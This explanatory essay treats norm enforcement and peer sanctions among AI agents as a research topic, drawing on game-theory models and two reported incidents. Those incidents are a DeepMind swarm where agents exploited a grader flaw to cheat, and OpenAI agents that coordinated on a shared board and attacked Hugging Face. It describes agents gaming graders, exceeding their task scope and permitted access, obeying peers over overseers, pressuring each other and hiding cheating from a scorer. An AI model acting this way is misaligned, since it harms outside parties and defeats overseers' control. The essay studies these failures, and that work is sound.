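A reader of *Social drives 2* raised a different objection, that approval reward can keep norm enforcement going but some other motive must have started it. Byrnes tentatively replied that social patterns first arise from non-social causes and then become part of what people approve of. If that is right, approval reward by itself does not favour good norms over bad ones.

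In the discussion of *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes writes of "strong concerns" that approval reward would not work for aligning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, though he has no proof that it would fail. He describes a drive that people may have and that developers might try to build. His account gives no reason to expect that a model rewarded by an AI judge will come to care what its human overseers think.

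## Peer sanctions: what they protect and how they fail

A group can keep a norm even if none of its members cares what the others think, as long as breaking the norm leaves a member worse off than following it. The two coding agents from earlier can each investigate a broken test or leave it to the other. Suppose a selfish agent gets 3 points for leaving the test while the other investigates, 2 if both investigate, 1 if both leave it and 0 for investigating alone. Leaving the test then always earns one point more than investigating. A penalty of 1.5 points for leaving it makes investigating the better choice, whatever the other agent does.

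Penalties work on people too. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, describe experiments in which players contribute to a common fund. Without punishment, a few players who hold back lead others to do the same, until contributions approach zero. If players can punish those who hold back, contributions stabilise. Punishment works better when people also state the norm. *Punish and Voice* found, in simulations and in the laboratory, that stating the norm raised cooperation and material punishment then maintained it.

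With AI agents, a penalty may teach only the agent that receives it, as the *NormGym* result suggests.

The example of the two coding agents also leaves out who imposes the penalty, and why that agent would go to the trouble.

### Axelrod's norms game

The political scientist Robert Axelrod built this problem into a simulation in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Twenty agents take turns getting a chance to break a norm, with these payoffs:

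| Event | Who is affected | Points |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks the norm | The offender | +3 |
| | Each of the other 19 agents | −1 |
| An agent punishes an offender | The offender | −9 |
| | The punisher | −2 |

Each time an agent has a chance to break the norm, the model draws a random number S between 0 and 1, the chance that any given agent will see an offence. Each agent has two traits, boldness and vengefulness. It breaks the norm if its boldness is greater than S, and it punishes an offence it sees with a probability equal to its vengefulness. After four rounds, agents that scored well above average leave two copies of themselves and those well below average leave none. Small random mutations keep the traits varied.

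Punishment can strongly deter offences in this game. If each agent has a 50% chance of seeing an offence and a 50% chance of punishing an offence it sees, the offender can expect 4.75 punishments. It would gain 3 points from the offence and lose about 43 from the punishments.

Because agents multiply according to how they do compared with others, what counts is the offender's lead over the rest. With vengefulness V, an offence brings the offender 3 − 171VS points on average. Each other agent loses 1 point from the offence and 2VS from punishing it, so the offender's lead is

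3 − 171VS + 1 + 2VS = 4 − 169VS.

Breaking the norm therefore pays whenever S is below 4/(169V).

| Share of observers who punish | Breaking the norm pays if each agent's chance of seeing it is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 24% |
| Less than 2.4% | Any chance, even certainty |

Each punishment takes 2 points from the punisher, while all the other law-abiding agents benefit from the deterrence without losing any. An agent that follows the norm but never punishes therefore does better than one that also punishes. Vengefulness declines, and the group moves down the table until agents gain from offending even in full view. This is the second-order free-rider problem, in which the free riders obey the norm but leave others to enforce it. Henrich and Boyd (2001) cite a result by Boyd and Richerson that punishing cannot spread beyond a modest share of the group, even when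 it brings the punisher some private benefit.

Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations and got three quite different outcomes, but he concluded that the norm would usually collapse. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) repeated it 1,000 times for up to a million generations each, and the norm collapsed almost every time.

Developers choose which AI agents to keep, which has an effect like natural selection. A coding agent that stops to object to a colleague's report finishes less of its own work. A developer who keeps the agents that finish the most tasks will gradually remove the ones that enforce the norm.

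### Punishing those who do not punish

Axelrod's solution was a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who let offences pass. If an agent sees an offence and does nothing, each of the 18 remaining agents has the same chance S of noticing. Those that notice punish the agent with the same probability V, and again the punisher loses 2 points and the punished agent loses 9. An agent that lets an offence pass now loses 162VS points on average, while one that punishes it loses 2. If everyone is fully vengeful (V = 1), an agent loses fewer points by punishing whenever S is above about 1.2%. The norm became established in all five of Axelrod's runs.

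Galan and Izquierdo got the same result after 100 generations, but the norm usually collapsed when they ran the simulation for longer. The metanorm's early success weakens the pressure on agents to stay vengeful. Once nearly all agents are vengeful, offending is worthwhile only when hardly anyone will see it, and an agent that ignores such an offence is rarely caught either. For long periods no one offends, so vengefulness doesn't affect an agent's score and can drift downwards by chance. When bolder agents appear, too few vengeful agents may be left to punish them.

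The result also depended on details that Axelrod had chosen more or less arbitrarily. With a tenth of the original mutation rate, the norm collapsed much sooner. It also collapsed quickly when Galan and Izquierdo cut both the penalty for leniency and the payoff an agent gives up to impose it to a tenth of their original values. They consider these lower values more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but rarely at those who don't complain about the lateness. A different rule for choosing which agents leave copies could also make the norm collapse.

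By contrast, raising the reward for an offence from 3 to 10 points kept the norm in place in almost all runs. Offences became more common, so agents that let them pass were caught more often and vengefulness stayed high. A norm may therefore last longer when members constantly test it than when hardly anyone is tempted to break it.

All of this assumes that an agent is as willing to punish colleagues who let offenders go unpunished as it is to punish offenders. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last if an agent's willingness to do each could differ, because it could then save points by punishing only offenders. Adding another level of punishment for agents that do this would leave the same problem, since agents could save points by not carrying out the added punishment.

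Even a weak conformist bias, a tendency to do as the majority does, could keep members punishing violations when almost everyone obeys, because there is then little to punish and punishers lose little by doing it. Members can also share the burden. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which cooperation can survive if enough members punish cheats together. Overseers of AI agents have a simpler option because, unlike a tribe or village, they set the payoffs. They can ensure that an agent loses nothing by reporting a violation, or even reward it for doing so.

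### Cooperation, or anything else

Whether punishment deters an offender in Axelrod's game depends mainly on how the 3 points gained by offending compare with the expected punishment, 171VS. The harm to others, one point each, hardly matters. Punishment would therefore work nearly as well for a rule that helps nobody or leaves the whole group worse off.

In *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992), Boyd and Richerson analysed "moralistic" strategies, which follow a rule and punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish. They showed that if the punishment is severe enough, such strategies can stabilise any behaviour that disadvantages the individual, whether or not the group benefits. Richerson and colleagues cite the paper to help explain why different societies solve the same problem with such different institutions. Many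 arrangements are stable once in place, and history determines which one a group ends up with.

Suppose the reviewers in a coding team send back every report that mentions a broken test, and complain about any reviewer that accepts such a report. An honest agent in this team faces the same pressure as a dishonest agent in a team that insists on full reports. So an overseer who sees agents policing one another can infer that they have a norm, but not whether it is the right one.

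People also enforce harmful rules. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes a version of the common-fund game in which every contribution made both the contributor and the group poorer. Players still contributed more when they could punish one another.

Members of a group may enforce a rule they don't believe in. In *The Emperor's Dilemma* (2005), Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy simulated a population in which a few agents sincerely support a norm and most privately oppose it. Opponents may comply under pressure, and they may also pressure others, because punishing a deviant makes their own compliance look sincere. This adds to the pressure that keeps other opponents quiet. The unpopular norm could not take over when every agent could see every other, but when agents saw only their neighbours, it could take hold locally and then spread. A few links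 between distant agents made this less likely.

In the metastable groups of the opinion experiment, members also sustained a position that went against their own leanings, but they did so only by stating it, without penalising dissent. A group that does penalise dissent should be harder to move from such a position, because the first agent to return to its own view would be penalised.

It is unclear whether AI agents would punish others to appear sincere. The private questions that Muralidharan and colleagues asked could help answer this. If most agents in a team privately call failure reports acceptable but reject them in review, they are enforcing a norm they do not hold. Having the same agents review anonymously could also help, because an agent that punishes only for show should stop when nobody can tell who did it.

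### Protest in a swarm of mathematicians

In an experiment at Google DeepMind, many agents objected to cheating but could not punish it. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri et al., 2026) describes the experiment. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, the researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents could post on a public board, send one another direct messages and read a shared library. Whenever the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library. Every agent's instructions prohibited cheating and warned that attempts would be detected and earn no credit.

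In the first 57 minutes, the swarm solved 37 problems honestly. Then an agent called prover-theta found a flaw in the grader that let it submit solutions without a real proof and have them accepted. Other agents came across these submissions in the library and worked out the method. Within 27 minutes, the swarm had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
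| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and protested |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on honest proofs until no problems were left |

Excluding the 62 unaware agents, 24 of the remaining 38 (63%) refused to cheat and objected, so The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* is too harsh in concluding that the instruction not to cheat "failed entirely". The instruction did fail to protect the problems, because a few cheats were enough to take them all.

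The converts had two reasons to start cheating. First, the threat in their instructions looked empty. They saw other agents' false proofs pass the grader and enter the library without consequences, and one agent reasoned that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Second, the credit system closed each problem for good once any agent submitted an accepted proof, so an honest agent could lose a problem it was still working on to a colleague that cheated. Clark reports that some agents gave up on honest proofs after this happened to them repeatedly.

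Bicchieri's definition of a norm fits the converts well. They seem to have been willing to follow the rule as long as others followed it and someone minded if they did not, and within minutes they had evidence that neither condition held. The exploiters never had this conditional preference, or had it only weakly. A single visible rejection might have made a difference to the converts, because it would have shown that the threat was real.

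The whistleblowers objected to the cheating. Prover-beta checked the library, told three colleagues privately that they had been "swindled", demanded disqualifications and stopped proving theorems in protest. Prover-rho confirmed that the flaw could be exploited but declined to use it, filed a bug report and posted a public warning. Others called on the organisers to withdraw credit and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed technical repairs.

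None of this stopped the cheating. The agents sent their complaints to a feedback tool that they believed reached the organisers, but The Next Web reports that the researchers read the messages only after the run. The agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise its author. In terms of Axelrod's game, offences were easy to see and many observers wanted to punish them, but the penalty was zero. The grader's acceptance was also an official signal that contradicted the protests. Honest warnings had also failed against such a signal in Vaid's coding teams.

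A person reading the complaints might still have been too late to prevent the damage. Prover-rho publicly warned that all the problems had already been solved by cheating. Even then, the organisers could have struck out the false proofs and reopened the 34 problems, as the whistleblowers asked. An agent that expects this has little reason to hurry, since any problem claimed by cheating will be reopened.

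The shares in the table describe one run. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it was probably not a fluke, but this does not show that a quarter of agents will usually object. Some agents may also have objected more loudly because they thought they were being tested. Prover-phi suspected that the organisers had planted the problems to test its alignment.

The library and the message board that spread the cheat also allowed honest agents to discover it. Stopping agents from communicating would have left the grader as the only check. According to Clark, the DeepMind team instead recommends channels that people can audit, graduated sanctions, and a way to settle disputes. These recommendations follow the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries.

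### When agents misuse the power to punish

Agents with the power to punish can use it against honest rivals. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this in three simulated environments in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*. Marketing agents competed for votes on their social media posts, chatbots competed for users, and fishing companies shared a lake whose fish stock could collapse if they took too much. Each environment had written norms based on real policies, such as a ban on deceptive advertising.

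Half the agents in each group were good and half were bad. There were four versions of the bad agents. One was a Qwen model fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with advertising or fishing. The other three had prompts that ranged from telling the agent to win at all costs to explicitly telling it to use reports as a weapon. Any agent could report another, and at first a single report removed its target from the competition.

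The fine-tuned bad agents broke the norms more often than the good ones, and in the marketing and chatbot environments they also filed many reports against innocent rivals. Good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. Only bad agents wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor, and a few of them tried to recruit others to file reports.

In the fishing environment, the same fine-tuned agents mostly told the truth. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' interests. A marketing agent gains from the removal of any rival, honest or not, while a fishing company gains most from the removal of one that overfishes. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests peer reports are most trustworthy where a violation directly harms the agent that reports it. But this pattern did not hold for agents prompted to win at all costs, whose indiscriminate reports removed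 most of the fishing companies within three rounds.

One remedy is to check reports before acting on them. Ye and Steinhardt had a small language model compare the accused agent's recent actions with the written norms. That helped, but a bad agent whose report failed the check could file another in the next round. Removing agents whose reports failed stopped this, though it also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake.

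Their best method keeps a reliability score for each reporter:

r = (2 + v) / (3 + v + c)

Here v is the number of an agent's reports that passed the check, and c is the total penalty for those that failed. A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. When an agent reports another, the reporter's score is added to the accused agent's total, and a check takes place once that total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check, but a report from an unreliable agent does so only if other agents support it.

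If each false report adds 1 to c, an agent can offset its lies with accurate reports. The escalating version adds 3 for the first false report, 6 for the second, 9 for the third and so on.

| Reports so far | Score with equal penalties | Score with escalating penalties |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 false | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 false | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 10 accurate, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.07 |
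| 100 accurate, 100 false | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Under equal penalties, an agent can file 33 false reports in every 100 and still have a single report from it be enough to trigger a check. Under escalating penalties, it can file only 5 false reports in its first 100, and the share keeps shrinking after that.

Ye and Steinhardt scored each method by how many bad agents it removed for a given share of good agents removed. A score of 1 means the method did no better than removing agents at random. The first three results columns are for fine-tuned bad agents, and the last shows each method's worst result across all 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent.

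| What the platform does | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Worst of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checks every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Also removes authors of failed reports | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Uses reliability scores, equal penalties | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Uses reliability scores, escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

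Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, though no method was best in all of them. In the paper's main comparison, the best method wrongly removed half as many good agents as the original rule while catching the same share of bad ones. In 8 of the 12 combinations, it also cost less than checking every report, because reports from known liars no longer triggered a check, but in the most expensive case it cost 71% more.

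The scores are noisy. With escalating penalties, the marketing environment scored 2.76 over eight runs and 3.40 over four runs in a separate test. The ranking of methods with similar scores is therefore uncertain, but the original rule is clearly weak. The simulations also lasted only 15 rounds, and the bad agents did not try to fool the model that checked the reports.

In a longer deployment, the escalating penalty would eventually give honest agents low scores because it never stops counting old mistakes. An honest agent that is wrong in 5% of its reports has a score of 0.68 after 100 reports, slightly above where it started. After 1,000 reports its score is 0.20, although its accuracy hasn't changed. A system that runs for months would have to let old mistakes expire, or it would end up ignoring its most active honest reporters.

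### What ties enforcement to human norms

A reliability score records how often an agent's reports agree with whatever checks them. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, a separate model checked the reports, applying norms that people had written. Suppose a coding team uses the same formula but lets its members vote on whether a report is valid. If the team has come to accept hidden failures, it will reject every complaint about them. After three complaints, the one honest objector's score will have fallen from 0.67 to 0.10, and its next complaint will not trigger a check. The formula would then protect the drifted norm as efficiently as it could have protected the original one, as one would expect from Boyd and Richerson's result.

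An automatic check can fail in the same way, even without a vote. If the DeepMind swarm had used reliability scores and tested each complaint by rerunning the grader, the grader would have accepted the false proofs again, and the whistleblowers would have been recorded as liars. The standard has to come from outside the disputed process, for example from a mathematician who reads a few of the contested proofs or a checker built separately from the grader.

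Peer sanctions also need someone who reads the complaints and can act on them. A record of each reporter's accuracy is most useful in a large group, where no person can read everything, because it lets the reader start with complaints from reliable agents without silencing the others. The reader then needs the power to withdraw an acceptance where all the agents can see it, since the converts were persuaded by seeing false proofs accepted.

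Even a well-run complaints system only covers violations that some agent still objects to. If complaints about hidden failures stop, the agents may have stopped hiding failures, or they may have stopped objecting when others do. Ye and Steinhardt suggest requiring each agent to review a randomly chosen colleague every few rounds, which would at least produce a judgment when no one has complained. Overseers could also plant reports with known omissions and measure the share of reviewers that catch them. If that share fell from 80% to 20% over a month, the norm would be weakening, even if there were few complaints. Planted omissions would also give reviewers occasions to enforce the norm. In Axelrod's game, the norm lasted longest when agents kept testing it and those who let violations pass were penalized, so reviewers that miss a planted omission should be penalized too.

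## Cascades in which each agent waits for others

A norm can look secure because hardly anyone breaks it, even though many members would once enough others had. Suppose ten coding agents all report failing tests. One would stop if a single teammate did, another if two did, and so on up to the most cautious. Spot checks would find nothing wrong because every report so far is honest, but one omission could lead the whole team to stop reporting failures.

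### Granovetter's riot

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) provides the standard model of such a chain. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. In a riot, Granovetter's main example, the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, so cautious people wait for a bigger crowd.

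In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, one person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 join in. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody else would join, because everyone else would need to see at least two rioters first.

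A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. The two crowds are almost identical, so Granovetter warns against inferring what individuals want from what their group does.

In general, let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r has joined so far, the share at the next step is

r′ = F(r),

and the cascade stops where r′ equals r. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around 25. As long as the standard deviation stays below about 12.2, no more than about six people riot. Just above that value, nearly everyone does. The average person is no keener to riot than before, but the wider spread includes enough people with low thresholds to bring in those near the average.

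Chance also affects the outcome. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common, 37% of them will contain nobody with threshold 0. Another 14% will contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. About half of all crowds will therefore produce at most one rioter, although a crowd from the same city could also riot in full. Similarly, if a pilot team of agents stays honest, that is weak evidence about the next team, even if both come from the same population.

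### Sharp thresholds and smooth responses

The agents in the opinion experiment did not have thresholds of this kind. Each became gradually more likely to choose a position as support for it grew, and the model treated all agents in a group as alike. Granovetter's people switch all at once, and they differ in when they do so. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, connect the two with a formula for the probability that a person acts:

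P = 1/(1 + e^(k(T − L)))

Here L is the percentage of the group already acting, T is the person's threshold and k is the steepness of the response. When L equals T, the probability is 50%. The larger k is, the closer the curve comes to a sharp switch.

This is the earlier formula written with k and T instead of β and h. Substituting m = 2L/100 − 1 for the balance of opinion gives k = β/25 and T = 50(1 − h). An agent with β = 2 and h = 0.1 therefore has a soft threshold of 45%.

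Group totals alone cannot show whether agents respond with some probability or have sharp thresholds. If 60% of agents leave out failures when half their teammates do, each agent may have a 60% chance of doing so, or 60% of them may have thresholds of one half or lower. Running the same agents through the same situation several times would help, because with sharp thresholds the same agents would leave out failures every time.

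Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness makes a cascade less sensitive to gaps like the missing threshold of 1, since someone with threshold 2 will sometimes join after seeing one rioter. Randomness can also start a cascade in a group that has no instigator, especially if the group is large. For example, suppose each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking a norm without an example to follow. The chance that at least one agent breaks it is about 1% in a team of ten and about 70% in a group of 1,200.

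### Hidden wishes

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses thresholds to explain why some major revolutions surprised everyone. People who come to dislike their government tend to hide their wish for change while the opposition seems weak, which Kuran calls preference falsification, so the government looks unshakeable. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly larger can then make the government's support crumble. Macy and Evtushenko note that scholars have explained the Iranian revolution and the collapse of the Soviet Union this way.

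Unlike the agents in the opinion experiment, the people in Kuran's theory fear the consequences of disagreeing openly. They hide what they want until enough others disagree openly to make it safer.

*Would we see it coming?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the theory to AI agents that hide their misalignment. Its technical appendix, *Model and figures for "Would We See It Coming?"* (SophiaHatzPCR, 2026), describes a model of 100 agents, each of which reveals its misalignment once the number of others visibly doing so reaches its own threshold. The simulations produce an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first and then fast. They contained no data on real agents, but an incident at OpenAI soon provided some.

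### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many of those with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat and noticed traces of one another in a software repository they all used. Like the agents on the German wiki, they started leaving messages in a place nobody had set up for messaging.

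*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main account of what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

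The agents wanted to pass their tests. Within hours they had found a way to work out the answers, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not found its answer in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI was not running such a check, and the agents could have passed with the answers they already had. They had inferred the check from a paper about the benchmark, and the agent that founded the board presented it to its successor as fact.

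### Newcomers and house rules

Agents that found the board were delighted ("We've found other agents!"). The founder, which called itself PHASEONE10841, soon met a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget, which let it work for longer. The founder gave the newcomer its notes and let it take over the research. While the newcomer was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Many other newcomers joined an existing project without thinking much about whether it would help with their own task.

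Members also warned newcomers not to look at the worked-out answer to their task. They called an agent that had seen its answer "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to fail it. The group had created a lower status for some of its members because it misunderstood the scoring.

The agents made rules for sharing files and equipment. A shared item had an owner, and other agents could call HOLD to pause an action or VETO to forbid it. In one team, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was allowed to write to that location. It looked at what another agent had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

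The rules did not always work well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and went ahead when nobody replied. Another noticed that many agents were ignoring a hold but kept to it anyway. Under Bicchieri's definition, someone who follows a rule as a norm tends to stop when they learn that many others are ignoring it, so that agent may have treated the hold more like an instruction.

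In some cases, agents followed the board's rules instead of their overseers' rules. An agent that had obtained login details for an outside service reasoned that it was free to see what they gave access to because the board had placed no hold on them. Another agent asked the board for permission to email a dataset's owner from an account the agent had no right to use. A fellow agent vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the agent that had asked obeyed. The vetoing agent had the same handle as the one whose discovery had set off the attack, so it apparently accepted breaking into a company but not deceiving an individual.

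### Sacrifices for the collective

Some of the board's projects needed volunteers to run experiments that could ruin their own task and would mostly benefit others. The successor appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressured them.

An agent called KAM1196A promised to run one of these experiments and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that it was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the result could save hundreds. KAM1196A reasoned that although its gut was against throwing away the rest of its budget, fairness and the benefit to others favoured going ahead. It seems to have agreed, but Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it ran the experiment. In another case, an agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated until others told it to sacrifice its run immediately. It gave in after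 concluding that its own chances might already be close to zero.

Not all the agents gave in. The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment prepared to run it on itself, but cancelled minutes before submitting its work because the risk to its own task seemed too high.

The sacrifices are weaker evidence of altruism than they appear, because recruiters often chose agents that thought they had already failed. Still, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to volunteer. Poisoned agents did in fact have something to lose, since they had seen the right answer and could have passed by submitting it.

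### What the agents gave as reasons

Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
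| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the target program reset | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective, or returning favours | 21 |

Self-interest dominates the list, but each agent has nearly four labels on average, and the labels do not show which reason would have been enough by itself. The table also has no label for joining because others had, so an agent influenced in this way would appear only under its other reasons.

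At least one agent justified attacking an outside company partly by pointing to its peers. It recognised that the attack was beyond the scope of its task, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Many others also knew the attack was out of scope, but Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. They describe one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another that continued but avoided shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines.

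No agent in the transcripts tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it. Some said it was not their task or saw no way to do it, and others took their concerns to the board instead. The whistleblowers in the DeepMind swarm did protest, but they had a feedback tool and ran on a different model, and either difference could explain why they behaved differently.

### Was it a cascade?

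A September follow-up to *Would we see it coming?* on LessWrong interpreted the attack as the kind of cascade Kuran described. The trigger came at about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, when an agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face. A second agent called the discovery "BRILLIANT", reproduced it and shared the result. A third dropped its own project and set up a place on the board to organise the attack.

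The follow-up studies 533 agents that had joined the board at least four hours before the attack. It reports that their participation rose from about 20% at 06:00 to over 90% at 16:00. In its simulations, the same rise took about 20 minutes when all agents had the same threshold and about 13 hours when their thresholds varied widely. Because the real rise took ten hours, the follow-up concludes that the agents' thresholds were not identical.

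However, the real curve has only two points, and the timing of the second is uncertain because Wijk and colleagues do not state when participation passed 90%. They say only that by 16:00 most activity on the board concerned the attack. About 373 of the 533 agents joined as participation climbed from 20% to 90%. If the 100 agents in the table were everyone who joined in the busiest hour, the climb took at least 3.7 hours. This is a rough estimate, but it is far longer than 20 minutes, so the climb was probably gradual even if the ten-hour figure is wrong.

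A gradual climb does not require different thresholds, though. The follow-up assumes that each simulated round lasts seven minutes, because one agent took about that long to copy another's idea of a personal inbox, so twenty minutes is about three rounds. If agents busy with other work took three and a half hours to notice and respond, three rounds would take about ten hours, even with identical thresholds. The follow-up also varied how quickly agents learned what others were doing, and groups with identical thresholds still switched within about half an hour, but that result also assumes seven-minute rounds.

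Identical thresholds don't necessarily produce a fast cascade. In Granovetter's model, if 20% of the group has joined and every other agent is waiting for 45%, no one else joins.

The two points also fit a process in which no agent waits for others. Between the two points, the share of agents that had not joined fell from 80% to 10%, halving every 3 hours and 20 minutes. This would happen if each remaining agent had a 19% chance of joining in any hour, regardless of what the others did. The times at which agents joined are evidence against a constant chance, which predicts about 80 new participants in the first hour and 53 between 8 and 9 a.m. The busiest hour came later and had about 100, so joining seems to have sped up. Agents may have followed the example of others, but they may also have responded to new discoveries, which made the attack look more promising as the day went on. Wijk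 and colleagues also mention hundreds of agents switching to the attack around noon, as efforts to get deeper into Hugging Face's systems increased.

The agents had no running count of participants either. They saw a long, disorderly list of messages, and some had a rough sense that there were hundreds of other agents. An agent could still have had a threshold based on the messages it read, but nobody has measured one.

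Kuran's theory fits less well than Granovetter's, because it requires agents to hide a wish until others reveal theirs. Many of these agents were already trying to cheat when they were alone, and they found one another by doing so. They wanted to hide their cheating from the scorer, which the follow-up presents as evidence that they conceal misaligned wishes under pressure. But they kept trying to hide it after hundreds had joined. A large crowd protects each rioter from arrest, but a larger group did not obviously protect these agents, because each still expected a scorer to judge it separately. The larger group did give them more information and help.

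### Other explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that the agents shared an interest. They all needed to fool the same scorer, heard about a promising way to learn more about it, and each decided to take part. This fits the reasons in the table, but it does not easily explain why agents gave away discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues saw little free-riding and only a few explicit trades. A commenter on *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that agents helped others hoping for help in return. This is supported by the reasoning of one agent, which wrote that helping a peer would not advance its own task but that the collective might find a method that worked for everyone.

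Contact also gave the agents abilities they had lacked. An agent that wants to cheat but cannot will look much like one that is waiting for others to cheat. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. To tell whether an agent had lacked the ability or had been waiting for others, researchers would have to give an isolated agent the same discoveries without telling it that anyone else was using them.

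Training may have made the agents unusually persistent. About 95% of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI calls the "highly-persistent internal model", and an agent that never gives up on an impossible task will eventually try things it should not. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, so taking part did not require anything unique to the research model. But the report does not compare how readily agents on each model joined.

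Running on the same model could also have led the agents to make similar choices independently. There is good evidence that this happened with the message boards. On 6 July, OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased earlier agents' messages. By 8 July, new agents had set up two more boards, and the founder of the second did not know about the first. They could not have copied the idea from the erased messages. Training may have encouraged the habit, though, since OpenAI researchers said its models had been making such boards since at least May. A shared model is also compatible with a gradual climb in the attack, because agents with different tasks, budgets and reading would learn of the discovery at different times.

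The agents may also have been trying to be helpful. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* proposes that a group identity spread through the board, as agents that read about a "swarm" or "collective" began to act like members of one. It bases this on a handful of excerpts and notes that agents used several names for the group. If the idea is right, the language on the board should have become more collective over time, and agents that used such language should have deferred to the group more often. Nobody has published a test of either prediction.

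All of these explanations must also account for how agents came to be on the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that took part were at most 6% of them, and many had reached the board by looking for ways to cheat. The 90% participation rate in this group is therefore weak evidence of how an ordinary agent would respond to the same messages.

### What the records can settle

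The transcripts are good evidence that agents pressured one another, made and obeyed their own rules, and knew that the attack was out of scope, but much weaker evidence of how common each motive was. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (pieces of text), so Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to read them and did not have time to check the labels in the table carefully. The agents reading the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. The investigators worry that this made that agent's motives look better, and the group's coordination more impressive, than they were.

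Missing data is a smaller problem. The investigators could link 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in their transcripts. They had to estimate the times of individual actions. The estimates they could check against a known time were usually off by seconds, but some others may be off by hours.

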